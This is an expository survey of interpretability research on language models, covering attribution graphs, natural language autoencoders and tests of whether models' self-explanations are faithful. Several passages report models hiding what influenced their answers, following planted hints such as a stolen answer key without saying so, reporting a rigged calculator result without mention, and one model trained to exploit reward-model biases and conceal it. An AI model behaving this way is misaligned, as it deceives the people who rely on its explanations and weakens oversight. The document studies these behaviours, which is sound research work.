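The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the transcoder's outputs and the real MLP outputs, summed over all layers. The penalty grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers label the features after training, mainly by looking at text that activates them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

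Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding a term at each layer that cancels its error and by fixing its attention at the original model's values. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

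The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The connection from one feature to another has the strength

activation of the first feature × weight between the two

and the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature adds 0.5, and the errors subtract 1.5. The "Texas" feature then receives 6 + 0.5 − 1.5, or 5. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the nodes that have little influence on the output and group similar features by hand.

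### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features that favour naming a capital. Both paths led to features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped the "Texas" step.

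The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals.

For the main test, the researchers took the "California" features from a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They activated these features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

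This is similar to an interchange intervention, because the graph predicts a particular new answer and the original model gives it. Merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. In the earlier test, the "Texas" features did not produce a capital once the features for naming one were suppressed, which is evidence against the possibility that the "California" features favour the word "Sacramento" whatever the question.

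The intervention is less natural than a swap between two runs. The researchers chose how strongly to push the features, and had to push harder for some swaps with places other than US states. Suppression makes the transcoder's features negative, which never happens on natural inputs, so the resulting states are probably divergent. Some of the checks on other features are also trivial, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's output.

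The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Dallas result is good evidence of a two-step mechanism for that prompt, but it doesn't show how often such graphs are right.

### How well the replacement predicts the original

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by ablating features in the original model and comparing the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs put the effects in exactly the right order.

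They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement and the original, and compared the resulting activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4, where zero would be perfect. Over further layers, the direction of the effects became gradually less accurate, and their size could be very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the model continually rescales its activations, while the corrected replacement keeps the scale fixed. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for the long chains that make them attractive.

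An attribution graph can capture a model's general method but get details wrong. When adding 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to compute the last digit and the approximate total separately. Suppressing a feature for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should then give 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91.

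A replacement can also match every activation and still compute them differently. In an invented model with input *x*, each layer copies the one before:

h1 = *x*, h2 = h1, *y* = h2

A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce it with a single feature, f = *x*, that writes to both layers:

h1 = f, h2 = f, *y* = h2

The two models agree at every layer for every input, so the reconstruction error is zero. But if a researcher sets h1 to 0, the original model outputs 0 while the replacement model still outputs *x*. Suppressing f would not reveal this difference, because it changes both layers at once and makes both models output 0.

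Ameisen and colleagues found a possible real example of an unfaithful graph in a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a few early features, which made the graph easier to read. If the original model does contain the repeated interactions, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

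The graphs also leave out how the model decides where to attend. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the token "B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

### Describing an activation in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the fixed set of features with ordinary English. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

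1. The model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h for one token at one layer.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the model, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and produces a new activation, ĥ.

Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h by minimizing

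loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average.

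Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense, so both copies first went through a warm start. Another Claude model read pieces of text and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these descriptions gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for departing from the verbalizer's early writing style helped keep the text readable.

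Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction, but warns that explanations can be wrong. Bills and colleagues similarly scored descriptions of neurons by how well each description predicted activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

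But many claims in the descriptions are false. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more recent model, about 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description might give the title of a historical source that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check their conclusions by other methods.

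The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

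Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. The verbalizer's description of the line break mentioned rabbits repeatedly, so they tested whether editing it could change the rhyme:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description.
2. They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).
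3. They added this difference to the activation at the line break, rescaled to a chosen length: h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.
4. They let the model write the second line.

A vector used this way to push a model towards some behaviour is called a steering vector. With α at 0.5, the vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers describe the steering as successful about half the time. Even at the higher strengths, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

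They also tried replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planned words, but it had no effect on Opus 4.6. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be at another layer or spread across several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

The steering result shows that a direction derived from the description can influence the last word, but it is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the model did not simply switch to another rhyme. Rescaling also discards the original size of Δ, so an edit that barely changed the reconstruction could still produce a large steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might make "mouse" more likely in any text.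 Adding it at other positions, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "green", would help test this.

The edit changed false claims along with any true ones. According to the description, the last token before the line break was "rabbit", but the line ends in "grab it". The description also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt. The edit changed all of these mentions of rabbits to mice, so the test cannot show which of the original claims were correct.

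### From a reward to a penalty

The second steering test avoids putting the expected answer into the edit. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions also included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always chose an odd one.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions of the last character of the formula's tag. They then steered the model with the resulting difference vector at that character alone. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers. The edit did not include the word "odd", so the vector must have affected something that the model uses to choose its answer.

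The effect may not be robust. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, the first half of a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second half claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first half. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words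 changed the reconstruction. Suppressing the state could test the original claim, because the model's replies should become blunter if the state softens bad news.

They anticipate the reply that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by editing descriptions. They accept those results but point out that the evidence came from the steering, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a false description that identified the same state. They also offer a weaker interpretation of the reward experiment than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who think the description captures one of the model's beliefs. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had been told in its instructions that even numbers are penalized. The original state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

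Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, and the two steering tests do not refute them. Both edits changed the subject of the description, from a rabbit to a mouse and from a reward to a penalty, but neither changed only the role that the description gave to the state. A more direct test of planning would keep the word "rabbit" but describe it as a word from earlier in the text instead of one the model is about to write. If steering with the difference between the two descriptions made "rabbit" less likely at the end of the line, that would support the claim that the state was a plan.

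Šekrst and Geld also question the deletion test. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test did not cover claims about the model's reasoning. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, which suggests that being close to the right topic improves reconstruction. Still, true claims helped most, so reconstruction may give a weak incentive to describe the text accurately.

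They propose reporting a description's claims about the text separately from its claims about the model's reasoning, and marking claims about a state's role as hypotheses until they pass an intervention. Anyone can check the claims about the text, and the rate of false ones would serve as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. They suggest testing claims about reasoning by editing a clause of the description and steering the model with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment.

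That test needs a control, because the reconstructor might turn the word "penalty" into a vector that discourages even numbers even if the original activation contained nothing about a reward. Deleting the reward from the description without adding a penalty would better test the original claim, much as suppressing the "Texas" features tested whether the model was using them.

### Starting from false descriptions

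If reconstruction does not reward true descriptions, a verbalizer that starts out writing false ones might continue to do so. Another group tested this in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the training code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released but 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. For the warm start, Claude wrote the usual descriptions in one version and had to write false statements related to the text in the other. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, it claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

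| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit. "True" here means true of the text, because nobody knows which descriptions of the model's processing are right.

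The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Training also made the usual version less truthful. These results support Šekrst and Geld's argument in a setting where the claims can be checked, and give little reason to expect reconstruction to do better with claims about a model's reasoning.

The false descriptions still contained some information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description about the last token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on those parts reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn to use.

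Training did remove text that served no purpose. In another version, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training run. When Claude instead wove praise of Carthage into the descriptions, the share that mentioned the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so a repeated sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim could survive if it helped distinguish one activation from another.

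These results come from one small model and a fairly small set of documents. The claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 were true far more often, so the rates for Qwen probably do not apply to it. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than for either Qwen version, which is another sign that a better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a more truthful description.

### Which written claims have support from interventions

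Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence in each of their case studies, but they did not always intervene on the state described.

| Claim in the NLA's descriptions | Evidence besides reconstruction | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The next line will end in "rabbit" | Steering with an edited description changed the last word | The direction influences the ending, but the state may not be a plan |
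| Even numbers earn a reward | Steering towards "penalty" produced more odd numbers | The direction influences the choice, but the state may not be a belief |
| The model reused an answer it had already worked out | An attribution graph showed the same path | The account is plausible, but the graph is an estimate and also needs testing |
| The user's first language is Russian | Researchers found faulty training data that could explain this | The data probably caused the behaviour, but nobody altered the state |
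| The model suspects that it is being tested | The descriptions changed as predicted when researchers altered the conditions | The descriptions track something related to testing |

In the third case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the fourth, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the reply, which led researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. An NLA can therefore help researchers decide where to look, even if no one has tested its account of the model's reasoning.

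Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to check. According to Anthropic, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of it on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled tokens had such a description. Under that rule, if 0.1% of descriptions showed awareness in error, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged, so the low figure for ordinary conversations is an important control.

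The researchers also rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from representations of being tested. The descriptions generally changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. Steering partly addresses this objection because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the steering vectors came from prompts that mentioned testing, so they might add the topic of testing without any suspicion of being tested. These experiments also don't show that the state affected the model's behaviour. A researcher could test this by editing the suspicion out of a description, steering with the resulting difference in the reconstructed activation, and checking whether the model acts differently in the test.

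In one experiment, the researchers did know the hidden fact. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of these biases. Without seeing that data, an automated auditor with an NLA discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The verbalizer's output sometimes mentioned the Oxford study.

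This shows that an NLA can find something true that a model has learned to hide, but not that the verbalizer read it from the activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the study. A verbalizer made from an unaltered copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a useful comparison, because it could learn about the hidden motive only from the activations.

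## Explanations that models give of themselves, tested by changing the question

A natural language autoencoder needs access to a model's activations, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The reply may be plausible without being faithful. To test whether it is faithful, researchers change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

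In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, personality and skills. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

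### Hints that change the answer

This line of work began with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They pushed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for example by suggesting one in the prompt or arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models wrote out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the written reasoning justified the biased answers but almost never mentioned the bias.

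Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses similar kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers.

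| Kind of hint | How it points to the target answer |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it is right |
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation |
| Visual pattern | It always appears as option A |
| Metadata | It appears in a block of data attached to the question |
| Grader | A note describes how the automatic grading system works |
| Unethical | Someone supposedly got it by breaking into the answer key |

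The disclosure rate also depends on whether researchers check a model's reasoning or the final text that a user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two. When the grader hint influenced GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the final text left out the hint in 447 of 452 cases. Some answers used a euphemism, such as "according to the given information" for a stolen answer key. DeepSeek R1 disclosed hints more often but still followed the professor's suggestion in 328 of 498 cases, so disclosing an influence does not remove it.

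Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting thoughts into a model's chain of thought changed its answers, which shows that the chain of thought helped cause them. When asked to explain those answers, the models seldom mentioned the inserted thoughts. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible ones fairly often but extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

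These tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation has omitted a cause, but an explanation that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else. The tests also work only when hints change answers, so if better models stop following hints, there will be few cases to examine.

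### Inserted words and long explanations

A less adversarial version of the test inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the inserted word. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, even though such explanations don't show which words mattered.

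The score also counts mentions of inserted words that had no effect. It is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

| Invented model | Mentions of the 20 words that mattered | Mentions of the 80 that did not | Original score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Wordy | 18 | 62 | 90% | 0.13 |

The wordy model wins on the original score, although its explanations say much less about what influenced it.

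Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. Larger models generally had higher correlations. Half of the models had received further training to follow instructions, but this did not clearly improve results. Much of the difference between the two halves was due to the length of their explanations, since longer ones mention more of the words that matter and more of those that don't.

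A model can also propose the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models how to edit a text so that their own decision would change, then checks whether the decision changes. Larger models did better at this too. One prompting method produced smaller edits that looked more like human reasoning but changed the decision less often, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

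### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Random words and planted hints cover only influences that the researchers added. Matton and colleagues wanted to know which parts of an ordinary question influence the answer, and whether the explanations name the same parts. Their method has six steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question's background information, such as the candidates' ages. It also lists plausible alternative values and puts each concept in a broad category.
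2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed and everything else unchanged.
3. The model under test answers the original and each edited question 50 times, with explanations.
4. The researchers estimate how far each edit shifts the distribution of answers. This is the concept's causal effect.
5. GPT-4o judges whether each explanation implies that the concept influenced the answer. The share that do is the explanation-implied effect.
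6. The researchers calculate the correlation between the two effects across the question's concepts. A correlation of 1 is best.

The causal effect is the average over edits of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

Σ P(*y* | edited) × ln[P(*y* | edited) / P(*y* | original)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. In the nurse example, the two candidates had probabilities of 26% and 74% before the swap and 70% and 30% after it. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Its explanation-implied effect is zero.

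Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a Bayesian hierarchical model to combine information from different questions. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. They pool the correlations across questions in a similar way.

The divergence measures the size of an effect but not its direction. If a model's explanations called a candidate's age an advantage when it had counted against her, the method would still treat age as correctly disclosed. CEBaB, by contrast, used human-edited restaurant reviews to check the predicted change in each star rating.

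### What the explanations left out

The first experiment used 30 questions adapted from a test of social bias. One describes a rich man and a low-income man who signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, while the rich man was checking the oven temperature. The model must say who is "generally incompetent" and can answer "undetermined". Each table cell gives a concept's causal effect, followed by the share of explanations that cite the concept.

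| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| **Faithfulness score** | **0.72** | **−0.34** | **0.45** |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined". The GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when GPT-4o removed the information about wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, though his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training made the models avoid judging people by social group, and that the explanations hid this influence.

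The second pattern was hidden bias. Swapping the men's wealth made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now described as rich. This bias runs against the usual stereotype, and the explanations never mentioned the men's relative incomes.

Each score is a correlation across three concepts, so it is a weak summary of any one explanation and is best read alongside the table. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 although its explanations almost never cited wealth, which had a large effect on its answers. None of the concepts had much effect on Claude's answers, so its score of 0.45 depends on differences too small to appear in the table, and its 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

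Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The intervals overlap heavily, so the order is uncertain. Hidden safety measures were more common in GPT-4o, and hidden social bias was more common in GPT-3.5. Hidden social bias may be more harmful, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

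The second experiment used 30 medical exam questions about imaginary patients, and scores were lower (0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude). One patient was a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

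Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when editing questions, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may not change the model's answer, so the method would penalize an explanation that correctly cites both.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. They also argue that tests based on hints become less informative as models improve, and quote Anthropic's admission that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

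In their test, a second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question. It predicts the first model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations lower the predictor's accuracy.

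Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five models as predictors. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Each question had two possible answers. In most datasets, the second question in a pair was another record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol.

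Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The result held with different predictors and prompts, and when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. The gain grew with model size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

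| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, however, since explanations from a model with no access to the first one's processing produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. This shared part of the gain is not necessarily spurious, because the two models may often have had the same reasons, but it is weak evidence that a model was reporting on itself.

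Some explanations also clearly failed. For the models whose results Mayne and colleagues list individually, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of any dataset (6.0%), and diabetes had the highest (42.8%).

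Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have an NSG of 77.8%. The explanations' NSG was only 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has another cause.

### Whether a second natural question is an intervention

To test the effect of a patient's age, the researchers find another patient in the same records instead of editing the age. Although both patients are observed, the comparison can work as an intervention on the input because the model receives only a short text written from a template. If two patients differ only in age, their texts differ only in age, exactly as if a researcher had changed the number. If the patients differ in two features, the comparison is an intervention on both together and cannot show which one mattered.

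Using natural pairs avoids incoherent edits, such as the medically inconsistent patients that Matton's method produced when Mayne and colleagues applied it to the breast cancer data. But natural pairs can't test combinations missing from the data. Suppose the loan model gave the false explanation that it decides by income, and this explanation fits 98% of natural applicants. If a predictor would be right 75% of the time without the explanation, the NSG is (0.98 − 0.75)/0.25, or 92%. Only the rare applicants whose income and postcode imply different decisions would expose the mistake.

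The test can also miss an influence that stays the same in both questions. If every prompt contained the professor's suggestion, an explanation that left it out could still help a predictor work out the effect of age. A high NSG is evidence that explanations are useful for cases like those in the data, but it can't establish that they give the right causes. The score is also an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when the worst case matters.

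### Testing the tests on edited models

Tests of faithfulness often disagree, and usually nobody knows which explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, try to create cases where this is known. They make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer, usually by stating the false fact in the prompt. Both copies should say no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

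A good test should score the faithful explanation in each pair higher than the other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced diagnosticity, the share of pairs for which a test does this. Ties count as half, so random scores give a diagnosticity of 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

| Test | What it does | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
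|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | Cuts the explanation short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts errors into the explanation | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the explanation | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that matter for the answer and for the explanation | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
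| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The first four tests measure how much altering the explanation lowers the model's confidence in its answer (for paraphrasing, a smaller drop is better). The filler-token test did best overall, and most of the others were close to chance on at least one task. The table omits a fourth task, on analogies, because the edits often failed on it. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each copy assigned a higher probability to its faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, and for analogies this happened less than half the time.

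The success of filler tokens may be less impressive than it looks. In one variant, which improved the results on most tasks, the same short filler replaces every explanation. Confidence after the replacement is then the same for both explanations, so the one that made the model more confident beforehand scores higher. If the prompt describes Rihanna as a researcher, an explanation that describes her as a lawyer could lower confidence just by contradicting the prompt. The test would then be detecting that conflict, which is easier than detecting how a model reached its answer.

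The results also depend on how one scores the tests. In the first version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures, and simulatability scored 0.01 on fact-checking with Qwen. Counting ties as half a success raised the score to 0.50. The score for filler tokens with Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.89 between versions, and Zaman and Srivastava note in the published version that whether a rise in confidence counts the same as a fall matters a great deal. They first concluded that all the tests often failed to beat chance, but in the published version they recommend filler tokens as the most reliable test.

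This method can't assess most of the tests that change the question, because those tests need a new explanation for the edited question, and Zaman and Srivastava supply a fixed one that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. The simulatability test in the table also uses the original question instead of a related one, so its poor score is little evidence about NSG. The tests of hints, inserted words and edited concepts therefore still lack a comparable check against known answers.

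### Comparing the internal causes of an answer and its explanation

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) uses activation patching to find which of a model's internal states produce its answer and which produce its explanation, then compares the two sets.

They start with a question and a second version in which a few replaced words reverse the right answer. For example, if the task is to judge whether a sentence makes sense, "He drank the chair" might become "He drank the tea". As in causal tracing, they run the model on the second version and restore one activation at a time from the original run. They measure how much each restoration recovers the original answer's probability, which gives a grid of effects, one for each word position and layer. A second grid shows the effects on the words of the explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness,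 is the cosine similarity of the two grids and ranges from −1 to 1.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without instruction training, on 100 examples from each of three datasets. Each cell gives the score without instruction training, then with it.

| Task | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.18, 0.39 | 0.34, 0.37 |
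| Whether one sentence entails another | 0.08, 0.11 | 0.26, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.39 |
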